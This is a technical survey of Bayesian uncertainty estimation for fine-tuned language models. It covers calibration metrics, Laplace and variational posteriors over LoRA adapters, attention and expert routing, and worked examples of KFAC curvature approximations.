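# Bayesian uncertainty estimation for large language models: Laplace and variational posteriors over weights, their cost, and the alternatives

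## Calibration, kinds of uncertainty, and distributions over weights

Bayesian uncertainty estimation for large language models replaces a model's single set of trained weights with a probability distribution over weights. A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine those probabilities. Ordinary training produces a point estimate, which is one value for each weight. Bayesian methods instead use the training data to assign probabilities to many settings of the weights, then average the predictions from those settings.

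Uncertainty estimates should give people probabilities they can act on. For example, a clinic that lets a model handle routine questions and passes doubtful ones to a doctor needs some way to tell which are doubtful. David MacKay set out a practical Bayesian method for neural networks in 1992, but applying such methods to billions of weights takes a lot of computation. Most of the evidence for language models therefore covers only models that are fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) through small add-on matrices and then tested on multiple-choice questions. These results may not carry over to long free-form answers.

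### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. If only 70 out of 100 such answers are correct, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points, so it is overconfident.

The expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to a whole test set. Sort the predictions into K bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

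ECE = Σₖ (|Bₖ| / N) × |acc(Bₖ) − conf(Bₖ)|

Here Bₖ is the set of predictions in bin k, N is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the average accuracy and confidence within the bin. Confidence is the probability of the option the model ranks highest. Work on Bayesian fine-tuning mostly uses 15 bins. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from SRI International that compares Bayesian methods with simple baselines, does too. The 100 answers above all fall into one bin, so their ECE is 0.2.

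A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful model. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) note in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* that a completely random predictor can have an ECE of zero, because its confidence is exactly as low as its accuracy. Samplawski and colleagues came close to this when they fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, on 640 questions from Winogrande, a set of two-choice puzzles about which name or noun fills a blank in a sentence. With a Bayesian method called BLoB, the model had an ECE of 0.016 but an accuracy of 50.1%, about the same as guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a higher accuracy, 57.4%, but a much worse ECE of 0.401.

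The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is harder to fool. It is the average of minus the log probability that the model gave to the correct answer:

NLL = −(1/N) Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ)

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. On a two-choice question, putting 0.9 on the right answer gives a loss of 0.105 nats, while putting 0.99 on the wrong one leaves 0.01 for the right one and gives a loss of 4.6. A model that always answers 50/50 scores 0.693, the natural log of 2, so a useful model should score lower than that. The coin-flipping model above scored 0.694.

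The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, with 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, averaged over questions. Its penalty is bounded, so a few confident wrong answers affect it less than they affect the NLL. Papers use two versions of the score, so their results may not be comparable. Samplawski and colleagues sum the squared errors over all options, which gives a 50/50 prediction on two options a score of 0.5. Jiang and Park (2026), in *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, take the squared difference between a single confidence value and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, which gives the same prediction a score of 0.25.

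If the 100 answers were to two-choice questions and 70 were right, a confidence of 0.9 in every answer would give an average NLL of 0.765, while a confidence of 0.7 would give 0.611. A coin flip with a confidence of 0.5 gives 0.693, so overconfidence alone can make a model that is right 70% of the time score worse than a coin flip.

### Averaging over weights

Write θ for the weights and D for the training data. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a setting of the weights after training:

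p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The term p(θ) is the prior, the distribution assumed before training. Yang and colleagues use a common choice, a Gaussian centred on zero whose inverse variance, written λ, is the prior precision. A larger λ keeps the weights closer to zero. The term p(D | θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the training answers, and p(D) is a constant that makes everything add up to one. The left-hand side is the posterior. To predict the answer y to a new question x, average the predictions of all settings of the weights in proportion to their posterior probability:

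p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network. It runs over every weight, and the output depends on the weights through many nonlinear layers, so there is no formula for the answer. Trying every combination of weights is also infeasible, since even two values for each of six million weights would give 2 to the power of six million combinations. The posterior can't be computed exactly either, because its constant p(D) is an integral of the same kind.

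Practitioners therefore approximate twice. They replace the posterior with a simpler distribution q, often a Gaussian, and they replace the integral with an average over S settings of the weights drawn from q:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, θₛ)

Samplawski and colleagues use ten draws. More draws would reduce the sampling error, but not any error from using q in place of the posterior.

Jiang and Park stress that the average must be taken over probabilities, not over logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. If two draws give the first of two options probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, the average probability is 0.745. Averaging the logits and then converting the result to a probability gives 0.909, which loses much of the uncertainty in the second draw.

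### Disagreement between weights, and ambiguity in the data

An averaged prediction of 50/50 can have two different causes. There may be too little training data to determine the right weights, which is epistemic uncertainty and would shrink with more data. Or the question may be ambiguous, such as a sentence where either name fits the blank, in which case no amount of training data will help.

Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, measures the total uncertainty in a prediction. Mutual information isolates the part that comes from disagreement between draws. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

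I = H((1/S) Σₛ pₛ) − (1/S) Σₛ H(pₛ)

Suppose one draw of the weights gives the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each draw has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the remaining 0.368 nats comes from disagreement between the draws. If both draws instead give (0.5, 0.5), the total is still 0.693 nats, but none of it comes from disagreement.

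The right measure of uncertainty depends on the decision. Samplawski and colleagues use mutual information with the Bayesian methods to choose which unlabelled questions to pay a person to label, since the model learns most from labels where plausible weights disagree. Jiang and Park use total entropy to decide which masked positions in a text are safe to fill next with a diffusion language model, which can fill them in flexible order. Mutual information can miss unsafe positions because it is near zero when all the draws of the weights agree, even if they agree that the right choice is very uncertain.

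A point estimate always has zero mutual information, however little data it was fitted to, because it is equivalent to a single draw. A distribution over weights can also have mutual information near zero when data is scarce if q is too narrow, because the draws then hardly differ. Measured disagreement therefore depends on both the approximation and the data.

### LoRA adapters

Most work on language models avoids a distribution over all the weights by using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of the network multiplies its input a by a large weight matrix W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds the product of two small matrices:

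h = W₀a + BAa

If the layer takes n_in numbers and returns n_out, then A has r rows and n_in columns, and B has n_out rows and r columns. The shared dimension r is the rank, and it limits the change BA to at most r independent directions. Many implementations also multiply BA by a fixed factor α/r, as *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) does. Training normally starts with B at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first.

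The adapter has r(n_in + n_out) weights, while the full matrix has n_in × n_out. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights and the full matrix has about 16.8 million, or 256 times as many. Yang and colleagues counted roughly six million adapter weights at rank 8 for all of Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights. A Bayesian adapter puts the distribution on A, B or both and leaves W₀ fixed. Even six million weights are too many for a posterior that stores the covariance between every pair.

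### Overconfidence after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually minimizes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the training answers. Even after the model ranks the right answer first on every training question, it can lower this loss further by widening the gaps between its logits. On a two-choice question, a gap of 2 puts a probability of 0.881 on the favoured answer, and a gap of 6 puts 0.998 on it. On new questions, the model's mistakes also get wider gaps, and widening the gap from 2 to 6 raises the loss on a mistake from 2.1 nats to 6.

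Small datasets make this worse because training repeats the same examples many times. They also leave many different adapters that fit the data about equally well, and ordinary fine-tuning returns only one of them. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number, can undo a uniform stretching of the scores, but it adds no information about where plausible adapters would disagree, so that problem needs a different remedy.

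Samplawski and colleagues measured the effect of dataset size with Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on nested training sets from Winogrande. These are the results for ordinary LoRA fine-tuning:

| Training questions | Passes over the data (approx.) | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 125 | 0.717 | 0.264 | 3.030 |
| 640 | 31 | 0.760 | 0.227 | 2.614 |
| 2,558 | 8 | 0.813 | 0.170 | 1.415 |
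| 10,234 | 2 | 0.859 | 0.053 | 0.362 |

Trained on 160 questions, the model was right 72% of the time, and if it was consistently overconfident, its average confidence was about 98%. Every run had 5,000 steps of four questions each, so smaller training sets were repeated more, and the effects of little data and repetition can't be separated from the table. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives some reason to think repetition was responsible. With the training set held at 5,000 examples, the NLL on held-out data fell for about two passes and then rose, while the graded quality of the answers held steady, so the task score alone would not have revealed the problem.

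Yang and colleagues reported an ECE of 31.2% and an NLL of 3.15 for Llama-2-7B after ordinary fine-tuning on the 640-question set. Newer and larger models are better calibrated on that set but still miscalibrated. In the SRI benchmark, the ECE there falls from 40.1% for the Qwen3 model with 600 million weights to 20.1% for the one with 14 billion.

It is less clear whether fine-tuning makes calibration worse. Lin and colleagues state the usual view, that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated and that fine-tuning on a specific domain often spoils this. The Winogrande results fit only the second part of that view. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was right 51.1% of the time with an NLL of 1.656, far worse than it would get by giving each answer a probability of 50%. Fine-tuning on 640 questions raised accuracy to 76.0% but also raised the NLL to 2.614. On two other tasks in the benchmark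 by Samplawski and colleagues, each with 10,000 training examples, fine-tuning cut the NLL sharply, for instance from 2.007 to 0.294 on working out the output of Boolean circuits. On illustrated mathematics problems, with 1,465 examples, the NLL rose from 1.749 to 4.757 and accuracy barely improved.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that fine-tuning on translation, question answering and mathematics worsened confidence scores for generated text about as often as it improved them. Across 216 combinations of task, model and score, 112 got worse and 104 got better. Among the statistically significant changes, the counts were 43 and 47. The comparison measured how well confidence ranks good outputs above bad ones, so it would not detect a model becoming uniformly overconfident. Scores based on token probabilities did tend to become overconfident on individual outputs.

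Small datasets cannot be the only cause of poor calibration. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models trained to follow instructions are significantly worse calibrated than their base models, whatever chat format the test uses. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), fine-tuning generally worsened the Brier score of models' stated confidence on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, raising it by 14.7 points in one case. The content of the training data seems to matter as well. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025), examples that matched what the model already knew tended to cause overconfidence, while new knowledge helped calibration. Plausibly, training on a question the model already gets right does little except raise its confidence.

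Ordinary fine-tuning can also produce a well-calibrated model. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to predict users' next likes in a Luxembourgish case study. Fine-tuning reduced the ECE of an eight-billion-weight model to 0.0056, and a three-billion-weight model reached 0.0087. A distribution over weights could remove almost no further calibration error from these models, so the first thing to measure on a new task is the calibration error of the ordinary fine-tuned model.

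## Choosing which parts of the model get a distribution

If the ordinary fine-tuned model is badly calibrated, the next decision is which parts of it to give a distribution. Researchers have tried all the weights, the attention patterns, the routing between parts of the network, the last layer, and LoRA adapters. Any part without a distribution keeps a single value, so the averaged prediction can't reflect uncertainty about it.

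### All the weights

Putting a distribution over every weight in principle leaves out none of the uncertainty about the weights. Storage is the first obstacle. A Gaussian over P weights needs P means and a covariance matrix with P² entries, which is 4.9 × 10^19 entries for seven billion weights. The table gives the space needed for several parts of a model at four bytes per entry. Storing each symmetric pair only once would halve the last column, which makes little difference.

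| Random part | Weights | Variances only | Full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 7 billion | 28 GB | 196 million TB |
| One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 16.8 million | 67 MB | 1,126 TB |
| Rank-8 adapters throughout Llama-2-7B | about 6 million | 24 MB | 144 TB |
| Rank-8 adapter on one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 65,536 | 0.26 MB | 17 GB |
| One expert router (1,536 inputs, 40 experts) | 61,440 | 0.25 MB | 15 GB |
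| Last layer (4,096 inputs, 4 answers) | 16,384 | 0.07 MB | 1.1 GB |

The fix that takes the least memory is a diagonal covariance, which keeps the variances and drops every correlation. For the whole model, it takes as much space as the weights. But dropping the correlations can make the posterior too narrow. Suppose the training data pin down the sum of two weights but barely constrain their difference. The posterior might then have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the direction where both weights rise together and 1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Each weight on its own would have a standard deviation of 0.71. The usual ways of fitting a diagonal Gaussian give each weight 0.14, which is five times too narrow, because they measure how far one weight can move while the other stays fixed.

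As a compromise, KFAC stores two matrices for each layer, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, and approximates the curvature between any two of the layer's weights by multiplying one entry from each. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each matrix is 4,096 × 4,096, so the two have 33.6 million entries and take 134 MB. That is twice as many entries as the layer has weights, but the full matrix would have 281 trillion. KFAC also ignores correlations between layers. For the whole model, it would need very roughly 56 GB.

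Even where storage is no problem, the results can be poor. In *Pathologies in priors and inference for Bayesian transformers*, Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021) trained small transformers from scratch with variational and Laplace posteriors over their weights, and neither method beat ordinary training. Variational inference cut accuracy from 97.1% to 87.1% on part-of-speech tagging, and from 97.9% to 10.1% on handwritten digit recognition, which is what guessing would give. The Laplace approximation did much less damage, but it raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.048 on tagging and from 0.022 to 0.035 on digits.

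Changing the shape of the variational posterior made little difference, but changing the prior helped somewhat. Cinquin and colleagues chose priors to match the weight distributions of ordinarily trained transformers, which improved the likelihood by up to 33% on digits but by no more than about 2% on tagging. They also examined the predictions of untrained networks with weights drawn from the default priors. A network that has seen no data should spread its probability evenly over the ten digits, which gives an entropy of about 2.3 nats. Many of the draws had an entropy near 1, so a Gaussian prior that seemed harmless as a distribution over weights favoured confident predictions.

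This evidence applies less strongly to adapters. An adapter whose product BA is zero leaves the pretrained model unchanged, so a prior centred on zero adapter weights is centred on a network that already works. The transformers of 2021 had no such starting point. Choosing the prior's width is still a problem for adapters.

### Attention

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. The network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each position. A score Φᵢⱼ measures how well the query at position i matches the key at position j. A softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns the scores for position i into proportions that sum to one. The output for position i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its proportion. These proportions are called attention weights, but the network computes them anew for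 each text, while the ordinary weights stay fixed after training.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Attention Modules*, made the attention weights random and left the trained weights as a point estimate. They multiply each exponentiated score by random noise before normalizing:

Sᵢⱼ = exp(Φᵢⱼ) × (−log(1 − εᵢⱼ))^(1/k) / Γ(1 + 1/k)

Wᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ / Σⱼ′ Sᵢⱼ′

Here εᵢⱼ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Sᵢⱼ follows a Weibull distribution with mean exp(Φᵢⱼ). The constant k sets the spread. At k = 10 the standard deviation of Sᵢⱼ is 12% of its mean, and as k grows the noise shrinks toward zero and the method approaches ordinary attention. Since the randomness comes only from ε, gradient descent can still train everything else. Training maximizes the expected log probability of the right answers, minus a penalty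 for how far the distribution of Sᵢⱼ is from a prior that a small network computes from the keys alone.

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a small pretrained language model, in this way. Its score rose from 86.5 to 88.5 on detecting paraphrases and from 78.8 to 79.0 on a reading-comprehension test. They tested uncertainty on a model that answers questions about images, using a score that is higher when the model is certain about right answers and uncertain about wrong ones. That score rose from 70.0 to 71.2, and from 65.3 to 66.8 when they added noise to the images. The gains are small, and the paper reports no calibration result for a language model, since the ALBERT scores measure only task performance. *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks* (2021) also treats attention weights as random variables, but it builds them into a deep network of random layers instead of converting existing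 attention.

Gaussian-process attention gets its uncertainty differently, by treating the attention output as the mean of a Gaussian process, which also has a variance. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which a kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. Given the values at some inputs, it predicts the value at a new input as a weighted sum of the known values and gives a variance for that prediction. Attention can be treated this way because its output is also a weighted sum based on similarity.

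The exact calculation inverts a matrix with a row for every token, so doubling the length of the text takes eight times as much computation. Sparse Gaussian-process attention (2023) approximates the process with a smaller set of points. In tests on text, images and graphs, it kept accuracy competitive and improved calibration. With the faster versions of this method, computation grows quadratically, so doubling the text multiplies it by four. In *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026) approximate the kernel by products of random features, which makes computation proportional to length. They also report better calibration at about the same accuracy.

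A kernel is symmetric, so k(a, b) equals k(b, a). In ordinary attention, a pronoun can attend strongly to an earlier noun without the noun attending to the pronoun. Early Gaussian-process versions of attention gave up that asymmetry, and later work recovered it with two correlated processes. A symmetric replacement can't reproduce the generally asymmetric attention in a pretrained language model, so the approach is easier to use in a network trained from scratch.

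Yang and colleagues object that random attention involves far too many unknowns. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each (a head is a separate set of queries, keys and values). A text of 30 tokens has 30² attention weights per head, or 921,600 in all. A thousand such texts have 0.92 billion, against about six million adapter weights. (Their printed formula multiplies by 30 texts where their own description calls for 1,000. With 30 the total would be only 28 million.)

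The count is right, but the distributions don't have to be stored. The method of Fan and colleagues computes each one from queries and keys that the network produces anyway, and k is a single constant. The only added parameters are those of the small network for the prior. With the ten hidden units they mention, it would add about 1,300 numbers per head of Llama-2-7B, or 1.3 million overall, regardless of the size of the fine-tuning set. Longer texts require more random draws, but ordinary attention already computes a score for every pair of positions.

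Yang and colleagues also make a stronger objection, which is that random attention changes the training procedure and so can't use existing efficient fine-tuning software. A Laplace approximation can use it, because it starts from an adapter trained in the ordinary way.

Random attention may improve calibration, but it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. The posterior over trained weights narrows as training examples accumulate, because Bayes' rule combines one prior with the evidence from all of them. Attention weights belong to a single text, and each new text has its own unknown weights and its own prior, so evidence about them doesn't accumulate across texts. With k fixed by hand, the relative spread of Sᵢⱼ is the same after a hundred training examples as after a hundred thousand.

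### Expert routing

Many large models contain mixture-of-experts layers. Such a layer replaces one big network with many small ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. A router multiplies the token's vector u by a weight matrix to get one logit per expert, applies a softmax and picks the experts with the highest probabilities. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) reports that every open-weight model in the top fifty of LMArena, a public leaderboard, used such layers at the time of writing.

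The router is an appealing place for a distribution because it is small and has a large effect. Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, a master's thesis at Imperial College London, studied IBM's Granite 3.1 3B. For each token, this model runs 8 of 40 experts in each of its 32 layers, using about 800 million of its 3.3 billion weights. Adding a little random noise to a router's input changed about two of the eight selected experts on average.

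Li first fine-tuned the attention layers with LoRA, then the routers, and then made the routing random with everything else frozen. There were three families of methods, which put the randomness in different places:

- The router's weights, using dropout, weight averaging or an ensemble.
- The logits, using a Gaussian that a small added network predicts for each token.
- The final selection, by sampling experts at a temperature that another small network predicts for each token.

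The Gaussian over logits worked best. It draws

l = uW + Δμ(u) + L(u)ε

where uW is the ordinary logit vector, Δμ(u) is a learned correction, ε is standard Gaussian noise, and the matrix L(u) sets the spread and the correlations between experts. With 40 experts the covariance has just 1,600 entries, against 3.8 billion for the weights of the same router. The network that predicts it is larger. For ten layers it adds about 9.2 million weights, more than the adapters in Llama-2-7B.

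The thesis compares this method with ordinary routing and with sampling experts at one fixed temperature. These are the results on multiple-choice questions, three sets on science and one on medicine:

| Dataset | Ordinary: accuracy | ECE | Fixed temperature: accuracy | ECE | Gaussian logits: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.746 | 0.252 | 0.716 | 0.107 | 0.740 | 0.015 |
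| ARC-Challenge | 0.882 | 0.201 | 0.824 | 0.038 | 0.880 | 0.012 |
| SciQ | 0.850 | 0.223 | 0.878 | 0.047 | 0.884 | 0.013 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 0.550 | 0.183 | 0.486 | 0.039 | 0.494 | 0.022 |

ECE drops sharply everywhere. Li concludes that this comes without a loss of accuracy, which is true of the science questions, but on the medical questions all seven random methods lost between 5.6 and 7.4 percentage points of accuracy. A clinic would probably not accept that loss in exchange for better calibration, since it could calibrate the more accurate model another way. Li doesn't compare random routing with ordinary temperature scaling of the answer scores, the fix that takes the least compute, so the thesis doesn't show that random routing works better.

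Random routing also helped to detect unfamiliar questions. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, Li used the entropy of the model's prediction to separate OpenBookQA questions from medical ones. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar question gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, rose from 0.762 with ordinary routing to 0.853 with Gaussian logits. For ARC-Easy, whose science questions resemble the training set, it rose only from 0.611 to 0.613. The learned temperature was close to chance as an uncertainty score, with an AUROC of 0.512, because training had pushed it towards low values for all inputs.

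Li and Wicker extended the approach to Qwen and DeepSeek models. They report that the ECE fell by up to 94%, the same reduction as the thesis found on OpenBookQA, with less than 1% extra computation. They also argue for modeling the router's logits directly rather than putting the distribution on its weights. Weight noise affects the choice of experts only after it is multiplied by the token's vector, so it is hard to pick a prior over weights that gives sensible uncertainty about the choice.

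The thesis's results partly support this argument. Dropout on the router's weights had a higher ECE than Gaussian logits on OpenBookQA (0.037 against 0.015), but almost the same NLL (0.650 against 0.652). The NLLs were also nearly equal on SciQ and the medical questions. Modelling the logits was therefore better on one measure of calibration, but not in the overall quality of the probabilities.

Gaussian logits have two drawbacks. The distribution is over each token's logits and not over the trained weights, so, as with attention, it doesn't narrow by Bayes' rule as the training set grows. The method also averages the routing probabilities over the draws before it picks experts, so the rest of the network runs only once, with one set of experts in each layer. This keeps the compute low but yields a single prediction, so there is no disagreement between predictions to measure. The variance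 of the logits can partly replace that measure. As a detector of medical questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.844, about as good as the entropy of the prediction.

### The last layer only

The last layer turns the network's final features φ(x) into scores by multiplying them by a matrix W. A last-layer method puts a distribution on W and freezes everything before it. If the weights for one answer have covariance Σ, the variance of that answer's score is

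φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

This formula is exact because the score is linear in W. Applying it to a distribution over earlier layers requires linearizing the prediction. Prediction also takes little compute, since the network computes φ(x) once and can then combine it with as many draws of W as needed. With four possible answers, even a full covariance matrix fits in about 1.1 GB. If the layer instead scores every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary, it has 131 million weights, and KFAC or some other approximation is again necessary.

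Yang and colleagues knew of only one earlier application of the Laplace approximation to a language model. It used DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, as a fixed feature extractor, so only the weights on top of it got a distribution. In a model with LoRA adapters, the equivalent is to give a distribution only to the adapter on the output layer, which Yang and colleagues do in one variant of their method.

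Freezing layers leaves out uncertainty about the features they produce. If the frozen layers give an unfamiliar drug nearly the same features as a familiar one, the two get nearly the same variance, even if the training data contained little about the unfamiliar one.

It is unclear how much the choice of layers matters in practice. In tests by Cinquin and colleagues, a Laplace approximation of the last layer did about as well as one over all layers. The ECE was 0.048 for both on tagging, and on digits it was 0.038 for the last layer and 0.035 for all layers. But both did worse than ordinary training, so their similar results give little reason to recommend either. Li found a big difference for routing, where Gaussian logits gave an ECE of 0.015 in the layers most sensitive to noise, 0.103 in the last five layers and 0.194 in the last layer alone. However, a router feeds into further computation,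 unlike an output layer. For a model with adapters, it is safest to try both the last-layer and all-layer versions on the task at hand.

### Adapters, and why fine-tuning

An adapter posterior keeps every pretrained matrix W₀ frozen, and many of these matrices have no adapter. Yang et al. and Samplawski et al. both place adapters on the query and value matrices and on the output layer. The feed-forward networks between the attention layers hold most of the weights in a typical model, but they have no adapters in either case.

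A full covariance over the adapter weights is too large to store, and plain KFAC needs far more memory than the adapter itself. The matrix A has 4,096 inputs and 8 outputs, so its KFAC factors are 4,096 × 4,096 and 8 × 8. B has 8 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so its factors are the same sizes. The factors for A and B together take 134 MB for each adapted matrix, the same as KFAC on the original matrix, and contain 512 times as many numbers as the adapter. For the query and value matrices in 32 layers, the total is 8.6 GB. Yang and colleagues avoid this by storing a low-rank approximation of each large factor.

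A random BA makes the whole matrix W₀ + BA random, so Samplawski and colleagues are right in a narrow sense that an adapter posterior still captures "parameter uncertainty in the full weight space". But no draw can change W₀ by a matrix of rank higher than r. If only A is random, as in BLoB, a rank-8 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can vary in 32,768 of the 16.8 million dimensions, or 0.2%.

The case for accepting this restriction is that Bayesian methods are more useful in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning datasets are small, that fine-tuned models are poorly calibrated while large pretrained ones are reasonably well calibrated, and that fine-tuning takes so much less computation than pretraining that there is room for more.

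The effect of data is easy to see for a single weight. If each training example adds an average curvature of h, the variance of the posterior after N examples is about

1 / (λ + Nh)

Once Nh is much larger than λ, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Going from 640 examples to a billion makes it 1,250 times smaller. At that point a distribution over the weight gives almost the same predictions as a point estimate but takes much more computation.

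A diagonal variational posterior learns a mean and a spread for each weight, which doubles the number of quantities to train. Common optimizers keep two running averages for each trained quantity, so each one takes up three numbers in memory. Using this posterior for all seven billion weights increases the memory for these numbers from 84 GB to 168 GB. Using it for only six million adapter weights increases that memory from 72 MB to 144 MB, which is very little compared with the memory the model itself needs.

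The claim about calibration is the weakest of the three, given how badly Qwen3-8B did on Winogrande before fine-tuning. The argument from data also has a gap, because a huge pretraining corpus may still mention a particular drug in only three documents. The weights that matter for questions about that drug may then be almost as uncertain as those of an adapter trained on a few examples.

An adapter posterior can't measure that uncertainty. Suppose the pretrained model gives a wrong dose for the drug with 95% confidence, and the fine-tuning set never mentions it. Different draws of the adapter may still give different doses, because the fine-tuning data leave some directions in the adapter's weights undetermined. How much the doses differ depends on the prior precision and on how strongly those directions affect the answer. The number of pretraining documents that informed the answer affects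 this spread only through the single value of W₀. If all the draws give the same dose, that is no evidence that the pretrained model had learned it correctly.

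## Fitting a Laplace approximation to a fine-tuned adapter

A Laplace approximation starts from an adapter trained by ordinary fine-tuning. It centres a Gaussian on the adapter's weights and sets the spread from the curvature of the loss around them. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where a small change to the weights would make the training answers much less probable, and wide where the change would make little difference.

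According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), MacKay's 1992 work was the first extensive study of the Laplace approximation. Ritter and colleagues extended it to larger networks in 2018 using KFAC for the curvature, and the Laplace Redux software package automated it in 2021. Yang and colleagues then applied it to LoRA adapters as Laplace-LoRA, and nearly all later work on Bayesian adapters has reused their tests.

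### From the trained weights to a Gaussian

With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the log of the posterior is, up to a constant,

L(θ) = log p(D | θ) − (λ/2) ‖θ‖²

Call the trained weights θ̂ and expand L to second order around them:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + gᵀ(θ − θ̂) − ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂)

Here g is the slope of L at θ̂, and H is the curvature there, the negative of the matrix of second derivatives. At a maximum the slope is zero, so the middle term disappears. Exponentiating the rest gives a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹.

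The prior contributes λI to H, and the training data contribute the rest. For a large network, the exact second derivatives take too much computation. They can also have the wrong sign in some directions, because training rarely stops exactly at a maximum, and a Gaussian can't have a negative variance. Yang and colleagues therefore use the Fisher information:

F = Σₙ E_y [ ∇ log p(y | xₙ, θ̂) ∇ log p(y | xₙ, θ̂)ᵀ ]

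For each training question, this takes the gradient of the log probability of every possible answer, multiplies it by itself, and averages the results using the model's own probabilities for those answers. The training labels don't appear in it. F is a sum of squares, so it is never negative in any direction, and adding λI makes it invertible. The approximate posterior is

q(θ) = N(θ̂, (F + λI)⁻¹)

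The formulas in the Laplace-LoRA paper leave out the logarithm in F and give λ the wrong sign in the covariance, so anyone writing their own code should use the versions above. Jiang and Park print F correctly, and Samplawski and colleagues print the covariance correctly.

On a two-choice question, let s be the gap between the two logits and p the probability of the first answer. The question adds p(1 − p) ∇s ∇sᵀ to F. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.0099 when p is 0.99, and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so questions that the model answers with near certainty barely constrain the weights. After thirty passes over a small training set, the model may answer most of the training questions with near certainty.

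### An example with one weight

Take a model with a single weight w that gives a success the probability σ(wx), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The training data are ten trials at x = 1, of which eight were successes, and λ is 1. The log posterior is

8 log σ(w) + 2 log(1 − σ(w)) − w²/2

The slope of the log posterior is 8 − 10σ(w) − w, which is zero at w ≈ 0.90. The probability of success there is 0.71, so the data contribute a curvature of 10 × 0.71 × 0.29 = 2.06, and the prior adds 1, for a total of 3.06. The variance is 1/3.06 = 0.33, and the standard deviation is 0.57.

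Now predict at x = 5, far from the training data. The point estimate has a score of 5 × 0.90 = 4.5, which gives a probability of 0.99. Under the Gaussian, the score has a variance of 25 × 0.33 = 8.2, and about 6% of the draws have a negative w and so favour failure. The average of σ over a Gaussian has no exact formula, but the probit approximation is close. For a score with mean m and variance v, it is

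σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

This gives 0.90. At x = 1, where the data are, the same formula lowers the prediction only from 0.71 to 0.70. Averaging over w therefore reduces confidence mostly where the model is extrapolating.

With only one weight, we can check these answers by numerical integration. Averaging over the Gaussian exactly, without the probit approximation, gives 0.91 at x = 5. Averaging over the true posterior, which isn't quite Gaussian, gives 0.92. The Gaussian and probit approximations together make the confidence about two percentage points too low, while the point estimate was seven points too high.

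### Curvature for an adapter

For a real adapter, F is too large to store, so Laplace-LoRA computes it one layer at a time with KFAC. If a layer has input a, and g is the gradient of the log probability with respect to its output, then the gradient for the weight in row i and column j is gᵢaⱼ. The curvature between any two weights is a product of two inputs and two output gradients. For the whole layer, it is

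F_layer = Σₙ E_y [ (a aᵀ) ⊗ (g gᵀ) ]

where ⊗, the Kronecker product, multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. KFAC gets its two matrices per layer by replacing this sum of products with a product of sums, as *A Framework for Strategic Discovery of Credible Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2024) explains.

The replacement is exact only if inputs and gradients are unrelated across examples. Suppose two training questions have squared inputs of 4 and 1 and squared gradients of 0.1 and 0.4. The true sum is 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8. KFAC multiplies the average squared input (2.5) by the average squared gradient (0.25) and the number of questions (2), which gives 1.25, about 56% too high.

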